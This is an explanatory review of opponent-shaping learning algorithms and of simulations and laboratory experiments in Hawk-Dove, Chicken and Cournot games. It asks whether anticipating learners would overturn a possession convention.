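For larger games, M-FOS uses one network to process the last episode and another to play the next. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two in a single recurrent network, SHAPER. A recurrent network's memory is its hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from each moment to the next. SHAPER clears its hidden state only at the end of a trial, a series of episodes during which the opponent learns.

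Khan and colleagues call memory within an episode "history" and memory across episodes "context". Suppose an intruder meets the same owner for ten contests a day. With history, the intruder can remember that the owner has fought in the last three contests, which is enough for retaliation. It needs context to remember that the owner fought nine times yesterday and six times today, and so to see whether the campaign is working.

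To test the value of context, Khan and colleagues cleared SHAPER's memory between episodes. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins a point from the other by matching its choice, this reduced SHAPER's average reward from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds. With episodes of 100 rounds, the reward stayed at 0.5, because a long episode alone reveals enough about the opponent. In another test, the opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER then switched to exploiting the opponent's fixed policy and averaged −0.8, compared with −1.25 without context.

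The second test has a direct counterpart in possession. If an owner has stopped learning and still fights, the intruder's best reply is to yield. An intruder with context could recognise such an owner and stop making challenges that won't change the owner's behaviour.

SHAPER needs the same kind of practice as M-FOS and still has the search problem. Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary search was effective in their long games. They also found that a method can beat a learner without shaping it. In the Coin Game, where two players race to collect coins, a trained player could take every coin before a beginner reached any, leaving the beginner nothing to learn from.

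### Explicit models of the opponent

M-FOS and SHAPER learn which behaviour earns reward without modelling why the opponent reacts as it does. Gallego and colleagues instead give the learner an explicit model of an opponent that reasons at a chosen level. A level-0 opponent ignores the learner, so the learner predicts its next action from how often it has chosen each action before. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to that prediction. A level-2 player assumes its opponent is level-1, keeps a table of its own action values (the total reward it expects from each action), and estimates the opponent's table from the opponent's observed actions and payoffs. Each further level adds one more table, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

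In one experiment, the learner chose between two boxes. An adversary put a reward of 50 in the box the learner had recently chosen less often and a penalty of 50 in the other. A learner without an opponent model averaged close to −20, a level-1 learner about 0 and a level-2 learner about 40. But a level-3 learner, which exploited a level-2 opponent, failed against a level-1 opponent because it overestimated that opponent's sophistication. Gallego and colleagues therefore let the learner keep several models and give more weight to those that predict the opponent correctly.

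A level-2 intruder would respect an established possession convention. It predicts that the owner, having seen it yield, will fight, so it yields again. It resembles the clever agents in the large-population theory, who predict what others will do next but ignore their own influence on it. Gallego and colleagues' learners value future rewards, but they keep their beliefs about the opponent separate from the state of the game that their actions can change. They therefore never count the owner's eventual surrender as a benefit of fighting today. Without an established record, a level-2 player can still become the one that fights, as happened against one adaptive opponent in Chicken.

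In *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) simulated how the opponent would improve. Their method, MBOM, first learns a model of the game from recorded play and fits a level-0 policy to the opponent's observed actions. It then simulates the agent responding to that policy, plays out the next few moves for each action open to the opponent, and finds the opponent's best action. Training the level-0 policy on these best actions gives a level-1 policy, and repeating the process gives higher levels. MBOM mixes these policies according to how well each has predicted the opponent's recent behaviour, so it doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule.

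The method needs the opponent's payoffs. The agent can work these out from its own payoffs when the two players' interests are completely opposed or completely shared. In mixed games such as Hawk-Dove, Yu and colleagues assume that the agent can see them while it collects its data. Simulating further ahead also quickly requires much more computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

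Starting from the possession convention, MBOM would model an owner who fights, an intruder who yields, and an owner whose best reply is to keep fighting, so every level would give the same prediction. Gallego and colleagues report a similar collapse onto one pure equilibrium in Chicken. MBOM predicts where the opponent's learning is heading, but it does not compare the outcomes it could steer that learning towards.

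### LOQA and Advantage Alignment

LOQA takes a shortcut around the opponent's learning process. It assumes that the opponent chooses each action b in state s with a probability that depends on the action's value to the opponent, Q²:

π²(b | s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ exp Q²(s, b′), summed over all actions b′

The agent's behaviour affects these values. For example, if it defects whenever the opponent has just defected, defection becomes less valuable to the opponent, who should then defect less. LOQA calculates how a change in its policy would alter the opponent's values, and through them the opponent's choices. It therefore requires the opponent's action values, or an estimate of them from observed actions and rewards. LOQA takes no derivatives through learning steps, so Aghajohari and colleagues could train it on the Coin Game in two hours, compared with eight for POLA.

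Gallego and colleagues built a version of LOQA for simple games that uses exact average payoffs. In the standard game, its formula predicts that an owner fights 73% of the time against an intruder that always yields and 27% of the time against one that always fights. The intruder would then earn about 0.27 by always yielding and 1.19 by always fighting. LOQA changes its policy in small steps, so an intruder that never fights keeps yielding, but one that already fights more than about 4% of the time becomes steadily more aggressive. If the owner's choices are five times as sensitive to its values, it fights 99% of the time against an intruder that always yields, and the threshold rises to about 23%, so an intruder that fights only occasionally does not become steadily more aggressive.

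An intruder above the threshold would keep fighting until the owner yielded. But the formula assumes the owner adjusts immediately, so it leaves out the injuries suffered while the owner is still learning. A LOQA intruder could start a series of fights that a patient planner would reject as too long.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA further. The central quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a player does after the two actions just taken than it expected to do beforehand. Write A¹ for the agent's advantage, A² for the opponent's, π¹ for the agent's policy and δ for the discount factor. To the usual gradient, Advantage Alignment adds the term

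β · E[ Σₜ δ^(t+1) · ( Σ_{k<t} δ^(t−k) A¹ₖ ) · A²ₜ · ∇ log π¹(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The inner sum is the agent's record so far, with recent rounds counting more. The next factor, A²ₜ, is the opponent's gain or loss in the current round. The last factor is a gradient that points in the direction that makes the agent's current action, aₜ, more likely, and β sets the weight of the whole term. The term favours actions that help the opponent if the agent has done well so far, and actions that hurt the opponent if the agent has done badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this leads to something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, the shaping terms in LOLA and LOQA have essentially the same form.

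They proved that the added term is zero when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. The possession convention is such an equilibrium, so a pair that follows it exactly will keep following it. The intruder gets the 0 it expected and the owner gets the 2 it expected, so neither has a gain or loss to put into the formula.

Occasional fights change this. Suppose that the owner fights 90% of the time and the intruder 10%, that neither yet reacts to the previous contest, and that δ is 0.9. After a fight, the ordinary gradient favours yielding next time for the intruder. The added term favours fighting again, because the intruder has just done badly and another fight would hurt the owner. The added term outweighs the ordinary gradient if β is above about 0.35. For the owner, both parts of the gradient favour another fight. The retaliation that protects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma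 could thus turn one accidental fight over possession into repeated fights.

Faced with an owner who always fights, an intruder using each method would be in this position:

| Method | What it must know about the owner | How far it looks ahead | Could it carry out a patient campaign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Its policy or recent behaviour, plus practice on similar owners | The owner's whole course of learning | Yes, if training has found the campaign |
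| SHAPER | Its behaviour, plus practice on similar owners | A whole trial | Yes, and it could abandon a hopeless one |
| Level-2 model | Its actions and payoffs | Its next action, assuming that it reasons at level 1 | No |
| MBOM | Its actions and payoffs, plus a model of the game | A few moves, at several levels of reasoning | No |
| LOQA | Its action values, or an estimate of them | The rest of the episode, with immediate adjustment by the owner | Only if the intruder already fights often enough |
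| Advantage Alignment | Its payoffs, to estimate its advantages | The rest of the episode | No, but accidental fights could start a feud |

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adapted model-free shaping to language models. In the expanded version of their paper, Gallego and colleagues also compared their own learner, which keeps several opponent models, with MBOM in Matching Pennies. Their learner averaged 0.86 per round against an opponent that reasons about it, while MBOM averaged 0.14. The two learners scored almost the same against simpler opponents. Gallego and colleagues concluded that no single level of reasoning is best against every opponent, which matters for an intruder that can't tell whether an owner is slow to learn or is also planning ahead.

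### Extortion and equal payoffs

How a far-sighted learner uses its influence depends on its aim and on the game. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. If that player uses an extortionate strategy, the opponent earns more by cooperating more, but the extortioner's payoff rises faster.

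M-FOS learned to extort without being instructed to. Lu and colleagues trained it against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and computes a best reply to it. M-FOS averaged −0.71, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. Against a naive learner, M-FOS earned −0.51 and its opponent −2.14. Extortion alone could not have produced this result, since a player can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection, so the naive learner never finished adapting to either.

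Extortion is much simpler in Hawk-Dove. Suppose an intruder always fights and the owner fights with probability y. In the standard game, the intruder earns 2 − 3y and the owner earns −y. As the owner backs down from constant fighting, the intruder gains three points for every point the owner recovers. Always fighting is therefore an extortionate strategy that needs no memory. Always defecting does not work this way in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the opponent's best reply is to defect too.

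McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, instead trained an "enforcer" agent to make both players' long-run payoffs equal whatever its opponent does. The basic idea is to use the agent's action in each round to offset the opponent's effect on the payoff gap in the previous round. The enforcer learns a policy and a second function that tracks these corrections, and it adjusts both after every round to reduce the remaining error. It needs to know both players' payoffs but not the opponent's learning rule, and each adjustment looks only one round ahead.

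McAvoy and colleagues trained the enforcer in the Prisoner's Dilemma against 100 random opponents in succession. At first, an opponent could easily exploit its policy. By the end, whatever an opponent did, the two players' payoffs lay close to the line of equal payoffs that runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so an opponent could raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's too. The enforcer gives up any chance of earning more than its opponent, and it has to keep to its policy while the opponent learns how to respond.

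Tit-for-tat can do the same in Hawk-Dove. In the standard game, a gap in scores opens only when one player fights and the other doesn't, which puts the fighter 2 points ahead. Tit-for-tat, with Dove as the cooperative action, responds to each fight by fighting in the next contest, so it never falls more than 2 points behind. An opponent that understands this can avoid mutual fights and earn an average of about 1 per contest by sharing or taking turns.

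An intruder that enforces equality in this way still undermines the possession convention, because the owner gets 1 per contest instead of 2. A myopic owner may get even less. If it learns a single probability of fighting and treats the intruder's behaviour as fixed, it settles on fighting half the time. The intruder copies it, and both average 0.5, as in the role-blind mixture.

Long-range shaping can also benefit both players. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its opponent 21.5, while two naive learners earned about 5.6 each. SHAPER collected most of the items that committed a player to defection, which left its opponent mainly with cooperative ones.

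Two extortioners do far worse when they meet. McAvoy and colleagues note that in the Prisoner's Dilemma both end up defecting. In Hawk-Dove, both would fight forever. Two tit-for-tat players start by sharing. If one fights by accident, they begin taking turns fighting and yielding, and each still averages 1. But if the player whose turn it is to yield fights by mistake, both will keep fighting until another mistake.

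## Simulations of anticipating learners in Chicken and Hawk-Dove

Several groups have run these learning rules against each other in simulated games of Chicken and Hawk-Dove. The simulations show how easily an anticipating learner makes a myopic one give way, and when two anticipating learners end up fighting permanently. The games have no owners or intruders, so they can't show directly how foresight affects a possession convention.

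Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Lu and colleagues ran a tournament between M-FOS, LOLA and two other learners. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, paired learners that can predict each other's choices. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 learners that meet at random. More recently, Gallego and colleagues ran LOQA against their own level-based learners, and Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, ran a tournament that included M-FOS and SHAPER.

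The payoffs differ a good deal, which affects how far each result applies to possession. In the table, "fight" means Hawk or going straight, and "yield" means Dove or swerving. The last three columns follow from the payoffs.

| Game | Both yield | One fights | Both fight | Fighting pays if the other fights less than | Average under a possession convention | Average in the role-blind mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
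| Standard game | 1 | 2 and 0 | −1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 1 and −1 | −100 | 1% | 0 | −0.01 |
| Hutter | 30 | 40 and 0 | −30 | 25% | 20 | 22.5 |
| Bouteiller and colleagues, longest runs | 1 | 2 and 0 | −2 | 33% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gallego and colleagues | 0 | 1 and −2 | −4 | 33% | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 4 and 1 | 0 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |

Adding 1 to every payoff turns Lu and colleagues' game into Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 200, whereas C is only 4 in the standard game. The gain from fighting instead of yielding is the same in Lee and colleagues' game as in the standard game, so their tournament is the easiest to compare with the earlier calculations.

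With Hutter's payoffs, a possession convention would be a strict equilibrium, because an owner who swerved would get 30 instead of 40 and an intruder who went straight would get −30 instead of 0. But players following the convention would average only 20, while players who ignored possession and settled on the mixed equilibrium would average 22.5. The convention would prevent collisions, but it would also eliminate the many encounters in which both players swerve and get 30 each.

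### One anticipating learner against a myopic one

Lu and colleagues let each pair learn for 100 updates and ran each pairing 10 times. M-FOS, LOLA and the naive learner started from random policies. The fourth learner, M-MAML, chooses its opening policy with foresight and then learns naively. Each table entry is the average payoff of the learner in that row. The figures in brackets come from a version of M-FOS that also learns its opening policy.

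| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS | Against M-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | 0.00 | −0.97 | −1.03 | −0.27 |
| **LOLA** | 0.94 | −85.96 | 0.87 (−1.50) | 0.40 |
| **M-FOS** | 0.97 | −0.94 (0.50) | −0.01 | 0.86 |
| **M-MAML** | 0.27 | −0.42 | −1.08 | −0.15 |

M-FOS and LOLA both win almost all they can from the naive learner, which gets about −1, the payoff for swerving every time. Collisions are rare. The two drivers' payoffs add up to zero unless both go straight, so the sum of their scores gives the collision rate. For M-FOS and the naive learner the sum is −0.06, which means a collision in about 0.03% of play.

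That is a far smaller loss than the campaigns in the fixed-pair theory require, because the naive learner had no habit to unlearn. An owner who had always fought would be much harder to persuade to yield in this game. With C = 200, the intruder would lose 99 from a single certain fight, while all the later prizes are worth only 38 to a patient intruder with δ = 0.95, so it wouldn't accept even one fight. The result shows that an anticipating learner can quickly win over an undecided opponent, but it is little evidence about a committed one.

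The result holds even without an enormous penalty for a crash. In Lee and colleagues' game, a player that meets a Hawk loses only 1 more by fighting than by yielding, as in the standard game. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 3.91 and SHAPER 3.92 out of a possible 4, while the naive learner got 0.98. Each pairing played 128 runs of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* repeats this kind of match-up with language models.

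Gallego and colleagues found much the same with LOQA. It went straight against opponents that ignored it or only counted its past actions, and they learned to swerve. Their level-1 learner, which only tracks how often the opponent chooses each action, gave way to WoLF-PHC, an older adaptive algorithm that yields more readily than LOQA. Their level-2 learner predicted how WoLF-PHC would adapt and made it give way instead.

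M-FOS lost to LOLA because LOLA became aggressive first. After one update against most random opponents, LOLA goes straight with high probability. M-FOS had to open with a random policy, and by the time it could choose one, swerving was the safer reply. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy too, it scored 0.50 and LOLA scored −1.50. Those scores imply that the two collided in about 0.5% of play and M-FOS won nearly all the rest. Even M-MAML, which doesn't plan after its opening, limited LOLA's score to 0.40.

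So a one-update head start can decide who gives way. This resembles a commitment race more than a possession convention, because LOLA won by threatening first, and neither player started with a rule that whoever came first should win.

### When both players press

LOLA's aggression benefits it only as long as the other player gives way. Against a copy of itself, LOLA averaged −85.96, so both drivers went straight in about 86% of play. Lu and colleagues conclude that LOLA would keep going straight whatever its opponent did. LOLA shows the same arrogant behaviour in the Tandem game, where the penalty is much smaller.

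Approximating the opponent's step may not be the only reason LOLA crashes. In Willi and colleagues' experiment, LOLA crashed when it used a straight-line approximation to that step and swerved when it calculated the step exactly. But Lu and colleagues' learners crashed even though their formula for LOLA contains the exact step. If their program followed the formula, calculating the step exactly doesn't reliably prevent crashes.

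Planning further ahead doesn't prevent the collisions either. When M-FOS met SHAPER in Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS averaged 0.06 and SHAPER 0.26. The two players together earn at least 5 in any round without a collision, so they must have collided in at least 93% of rounds. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores against copies of themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that both had trained only against naive learners and had mainly learned to exploit them.

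Lu and colleagues' results support that explanation. Their two M-FOS players, which trained against naive opponents at first and gradually switched to playing each other, averaged −0.01. This score shows that they rarely collided, but they could have learned either to share or to let one of them win, because two drivers average 0 in this game whether both swerve or one always wins.

Lee and colleagues' own learner, DUOS, can exploit naive learners and still keep peace with copies of itself. Its update rule was discovered through training rather than designed by a person. With a rule trained only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS averaged 3.51 in Chicken against naive learners and 2.92 against other DUOS learners, close to the 3 that each driver gets when both always swerve. But it did not give way to M-FOS and SHAPER, and mostly crashed into them.

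Gallego and colleagues saw a similar clash when their level-2 learner met LOQA. Each kept going straight because it expected the other to concede, and each lost 4 per round. Their learner with several opponent models recognised that LOQA would not yield and began to swerve. This raised its payoff to −2 per round, the most anyone can get against a driver who always goes straight. Results against POLA followed the same pattern. In a possession dispute, an owner that can recognise a stubborn intruder avoids a permanent fight but loses its property.

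Hutter's learners can also avoid collisions by predicting each other's choices. Each learner adjusts four probabilities: how often it consults its prediction, and how often it swerves when it has no prediction, when it predicts that the other will swerve, and when it predicts that the other will go straight. Each must act without a prediction at least one time in a thousand, which stops them from predicting each other's predictions forever. All four probabilities start near 50%. Hutter let each pair learn for 1,000 steps and repeated each pairing 100 times.

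Two naive learners never settled on mutual fighting in this setting. One learned to go straight and the other to swerve, and small differences in their starting values decided which did which. Two LOLA learners that calculated the opponent's step exactly could do better, and at some intermediate look-ahead rates both swerving was the most likely outcome. Two exact SOS learners did no better than naive ones at any rate. With the straight-line approximation and a high look-ahead rate, both LOLA and SOS ended in mutual fighting. Hutter explains the SOS result in the same way as the earlier calculations: LookAhead itself can favour fighting.

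### Choosing which learner to send

Hutter also considers "principals", the people who deploy the learners. Each principal chooses a learner and receives its payoff in a single contest after training. The table gives the average payoff for exact LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates and an actual learning step of 1.

| Own look-ahead rate | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
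|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with η = 3 earns 33.0 against one with η = 1, which earns 9.8. But a learner with η = 10 gets nothing from one with η = 1. Hutter attributes this to poor forecasts, because a high η extends the opponent's present direction of learning too far.

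Within statistical error, η = 3 is the best reply to every rate in the table, so both principals should choose a learner with this much foresight. They then average 21.2 each, hardly more than the 20 they would get from naive learners and well short of the 30 they would get if both learners swerved. The payoffs also vary between runs almost as much as they would if a coin toss gave one principal 40 and the other nothing.

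The same choice works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two principals who choose LOLA with η = 3 average 29.8 out of a possible 30 for mutual cooperation. Hutter attributes the difference to Chicken having two equilibria, with each player preferring a different one. A possession convention would address this problem because both players would know which equilibrium to expect.

Choosing SOS doesn't remove the incentive to be aggressive. An SOS learner with η = 1 earned nothing against one with η = 3, which moved towards going straight whatever it predicted. In the Tandem game, two SOS learners do better than two LOLA learners, but a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner. Each principal therefore does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, although both would prefer everyone to use SOS.

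Lu and colleagues' scores imply a similar problem for a population of principals. Suppose the principals choose between LOLA and naive learners, meet at random, and copy whichever choice earns more. LOLA earns more only if fewer than about 1.1% of opponents use it, because LOLA learners lose so much when they collide with each other. This threshold is almost the same as the 1% share of Hawks in the underlying game's mixture. The choice between an aggressive learner and a naive one is itself a Hawk-Dove contest, so moving the decision from the players to their principals doesn't settle who should yield.

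Lee and colleagues' tournament illustrates how aggressive learners do worse as they become more common. Before SHAPER entered, M-FOS averaged 1.60 in Chicken and naive learners averaged 1.64. Afterward, M-FOS fell to 1.34 and finished last of seven, while the naive learner averaged 1.53 and finished second. M-FOS beat the naive learner by nearly 3 points per round when they played each other, but it lost more than that in collisions with other learners that did not yield.

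Hutter got better results when the players met repeatedly and could respond to both players' moves in the previous round. Two LOLA learners then both swerved more often than in the single contest with predictions, over a wide range of look-ahead rates. A likely reason is that a driver in a repeated game can stop swerving if the other does, so sharing no longer leaves it open to exploitation. Since sharing yields a higher payoff than taking turns in Hutter's game, these learners had little need for a rule that gives one side the whole prize.

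### Random matching

Bouteiller and colleagues replaced the fixed pair with 200,000 learners, whom their program shuffles into new pairs at every step. Each pair plays one contest, and then both players adjust their policies. A policy is just a probability of playing Hawk, and the starting policies are scattered around 50%.

Before the population simulations, a single policy learned by playing against itself. Under the naive rule it settled on the mixed equilibrium. Under LOLA it played Hawk 70% of the time from every starting point, which is too aggressive to be an equilibrium and gives both copies a lower payoff. In a population of LOLA learners, however, the average moved to the mixed equilibrium, as in a naive population, although it took longer to stabilise.

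In both kinds of population, most individual learners became nearly pure Hawks or nearly pure Doves instead of playing the mixture, in proportions that matched the mixed equilibrium. Some had not settled on either strategy after 10,000 steps. LOLA learners moved towards a pure strategy faster at first.

The LOLA formula explains much of this. Take the longest runs, in which two Hawks get −2 each, and a look-ahead rate of 1. Suppose a LOLA learner that fights with probability p meets an opponent that fights with probability q. Apart from a positive factor that only affects speed, its slope is

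1 − 3q + 36p[q(1 − q)]²

The first part, 1 − 3q, is the naive slope. The rest is always positive and pushes the learner towards Hawk. When a policy plays itself, p and q are equal, and the two parts cancel when both are about 0.70, the figure Bouteiller and colleagues found. Each copy then gets an average payoff of about −0.47, compared with 0.67 in the mixed equilibrium.

In a population, the push towards Hawk is strong at first because most opponents still fight about half the time, and at q = 0.5 the factor [q(1 − q)]² is about 0.06. Once an opponent fights 99% of the time, or only 1%, the factor falls to about 0.0001 and the push almost disappears. The learner then behaves almost like a naive one, and its average slope is zero when a third of opponents fight. Anticipation can therefore delay the population's approach to the mixed equilibrium without changing where it ends up.

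Chance encounters and the sigmoid probably account for the split into Hawks and Doves. A learner that happens to meet many Doves becomes more aggressive, and one that meets many Hawks becomes less so. The sigmoid slows learning almost to a halt near 0% or 100%, so learners that drift there tend to stay. Bouteiller and colleagues describe this trapping in their Rock-Paper-Scissors simulations.

Because the extra term always favours Hawk, LOLA learners in a mixed population should become Hawks more often than naive learners do. Bouteiller and colleagues expected this too, but when they mixed the two kinds, LOLA learners made up half of the Hawks and half of the Doves. They don't offer a reason. LOLA did change the outcome under random matching in their Stag Hunt simulations. With a payoff of 1.8 for a joint stag hunt, once LOLA learners made up more than 86% of the population, everyone, including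 the naive learners, came to hunt stag.

The outcome is different again when the same two players always meet. Bouteiller and colleagues point out that each such pair in Hawk-Dove would end up with one Hawk and one Dove. The formula gives the same result if the players' starting probabilities differ even slightly, because the difference grows until one always fights and the other always yields. If they start with exactly the same probability, they move to 70% together. A policy that plays itself can't split in this way, since both copies share one probability.

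With the payoffs of the longest runs, the same LOLA rule leads to fights in about 49% of contests when a policy plays itself, 11% in a randomly matched population, and almost none in persistent pairs. In a persistent pair, each player can adapt to a single opponent, so the two can coordinate on who fights. A randomly matched learner can't tell in advance whether its next opponent is a Hawk or a Dove. A possession cue could provide this information at the start of each contest, even between strangers.

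### The missing possession cue

Lu, Hutter and Bouteiller and their colleagues gave the players no possession cue, and none of their simulations started from an established convention. Most of their learners began with random policies or with probabilities near 50%. The starting point could matter as much as the missing cue. Suppose an owner in the standard game adjusts its log-odds by a tenth of the slope and faces an intruder who always fights. If the owner starts by fighting 88% of the time, near the top of the usual range in Lu and colleagues' experiments, it takes about 110 fights to drop to 50%. If the owner starts at 99%, it takes about 1,080.

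*Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) comes closer to modelling possession by distinguishing hosts from visitors. Its simple reinforcement learners also learn whom to interact with, so they can avoid aggressive neighbours. They strongly tended towards the reverse of the possession convention, with visitors fighting and hosts yielding. The possession convention usually appeared only when fighting was worth much more to hosts than to visitors. These learners don't anticipate one another, but the result matters for the missing experiment because it suggests that even myopic learners may not favour owners, particularly if they can choose their opponents.

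No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested anticipating learners with a possession cue. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) provides groundwork for such a test. It treats social norms as correlated equilibria and aims to connect that theory with simulations of deep-learning agents. The remaining step is to add the cue to a game that researchers already know how to simulate.

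The experiment could use the standard game, with a coin toss before each contest to make one player the owner. Both players would see the result, and each would learn a separate probability of fighting for each role. Naive learners would play until owners fought and intruders yielded in at least 95% of contests. The experimenter would then switch one player, half the players or all of them to LOLA, SOS or M-FOS, and play would continue. In control runs, all players would stay naive, with the same learning steps and the same rate of random exploration.

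Half of the runs should start from the reverse convention, in which the possessor yields. If anticipating learners upset both conventions equally often, conventions are stable because of habit, and possession adds nothing. The experimenter should also compare fixed pairs with random matching, and record payoffs by player as well as by role.

A LOLA learner that works with log-odds has almost no influence over an owner who fights 99% of the time, so the convention could also survive simply because nobody can learn quickly. Repeating the runs with learners that update probabilities directly would show whether this is the cause.

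The calculations give fairly definite predictions for some of these runs. In a fixed pair, a single full-form LOLA intruder should not overturn the convention. An M-FOS intruder should overturn it if it has practised against owners with firm habits and the pair meets often enough for the later gains to outweigh the losses from fighting. Under random matching in a large population, a single M-FOS player should fail, because other intruders would get most of the benefit. The outcome is hardest to predict for two M-FOS players in a fixed pair, since it probably depends on whether they trained with each other or only with naive opponents.

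The cue should also change what happens when a LOLA policy plays itself, because the two copies can behave differently once owners and intruders have separate probabilities of fighting. For the payoffs of Bouteiller and colleagues' longest runs, the formula still has a resting point at which both roles fight equally often, now about 53% of the time, but any difference between their fighting rates grows. LOLA should therefore learn the possession convention if owners start out slightly more aggressive, and the reverse convention if intruders do.

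In a harder version of the experiment, the winner of a fight would begin the next contest as owner. An intruder would then have more reason to fight, because winning would bring an advantage in later contests as well as the present prize. M-FOS could learn to take that advantage into account, while a naive learner that considers only the current contest would miss it.

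## Laboratory experiments with people who teach or exploit learners

Unlike simulated learners, whose programmer decides how far they look ahead, people in a laboratory bring their own foresight, and usually nobody tells them how their opponent learns. To exploit that learning, they have to notice that the opponent adapts, work out roughly how, and decide whether influencing it is worth what they give up.

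### People against programmed learners

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, matched 681 people with computers that followed one of five learning rules. Each pair played 40 rounds of a Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms choose how much to produce. Each unit cost 1 to make and sold for 109 minus the total output, so producing more lowered the price for both.

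Producing a lot resembles playing Hawk. If firms could only produce 27 or 50 units, the game would be Chicken. Two firms producing 27 would each earn 1,458, and two producing 50 would each earn 400. If one produced 50 and the other 27, they would earn 1,550 and 837. But when firms can choose from the full range of outputs, the only equilibrium is for both to produce 36 and earn 1,296, so they don't need a rule about who gives way. A firm that could commit in advance would produce 54. The other firm's best reply would be 27, so the leader would earn its Stackelberg payoff of 1,458 and the follower would earn 729.

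The subjects knew they faced a computer with a fixed algorithm, but not which one. There were five algorithms, all with some randomness. Two were fictitious play and best response to the previous round. A third, imitation, copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. The reinforcement algorithm favoured outputs that had earned well before, and the trial-and-error algorithm kept adjusting its output in the same direction as long as its profit rose.

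Most subjects played over the internet for a place on a high-score list. Another 50 played for money in a laboratory and earned about €10 each. The table gives average outputs and excludes 81 internet players who could see only the previous round.

| Computer's rule | People, internet | Computer, internet | People, laboratory | Computer, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best response** | 52.0 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 29.3 |
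| **Fictitious play** | 46.1 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| **Trial and error** | 49.0 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| **Reinforcement** | 47.5 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| **Imitation** | 46.4 | 48.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

Both firms make the same profit on each unit, so whichever produces more normally earns more. People produced more than every kind of computer except the imitator. The best-response computer ended up close to the follower's output of 27. People gained an advantage over it almost immediately but took much longer to gain one over the fictitious-play computer, as the fixed-pair theory predicts.

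Earning more than the computer didn't necessarily make aggression worthwhile. When the computer used best response, fictitious play or trial and error, first-time players averaged slightly less than the 1,296 they would have earned in equilibrium. People who played again averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play. But internet players chose whether to return, so those who did may have been unusually keen.

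The best evidence of foresight comes from a comparison with a simulated player that was given the computer's next move, including its random errors. This player chose the best reply each round but ignored its effect on later rounds. Returning players outscored it against computers that used best response, trial and error, and reinforcement. The players couldn't have predicted the random errors, so Dürsch and colleagues conclude that they must have influenced the computers' later moves. Luck also mattered against the reinforcement computer, where the top scorer averaged 2,117 per round because the computer got stuck at an output of about 10.

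One player found that repeating a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units worked better against the best-response computer than simply producing a lot. Producing 108 drove the price to zero and lost 108 points, but the computer's best reply was to produce almost nothing in the next round. Without the computer's random errors, the next three rounds would earn 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 points, for an average of 1,520 over the cycle. This is more than the Stackelberg payoff and within 2 points of the best possible cycle. The player later commented, "tricked him". In the standard game, by contrast, steady aggression is enough to win the whole prize.

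### The imitator and the price of aggression

People earned less than half as much against the imitating computer as they did against computers that used best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Even the best players earned less than 1,296. The computer outscored its human opponents on average, as the theorem on unbeatable imitation suggests, even though a programming error made it slightly less aggressive than intended. But both sides' profits fell over the 40 rounds because the computer copied high outputs and the two firms oversupplied the market.

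Some people learned to hold back against the imitating computer. Only 1% of first-time players produced 30 units or less in each of the first five rounds, but 16% of returning players did, apparently because they had realised that the computer would copy restraint too. A patient intruder has the same reason to leave an imitating owner alone.

People were also less aggressive when they had money at stake. Average output was 42.3 in laboratory sessions where pay depended on results and 48.7 on the internet. When Dürsch and colleagues paid laboratory subjects a flat €10 instead, output rose to 47.7, which suggests that the difference came from the pay rather than the setting. The internet results may therefore overstate how long people would keep fighting if they had something to lose in each fight.

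Experiments against computers may also overstate how much people exploit one another. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played a similar game against other people. Those players produced 9% less than the equilibrium quantity, whereas people facing computers produced 33% more, or 17% more in the paid laboratory. The two experiments differed in length and other details, so the comparison is rough. Players might have thought it unfair to exploit a person, or expected a person to retaliate.

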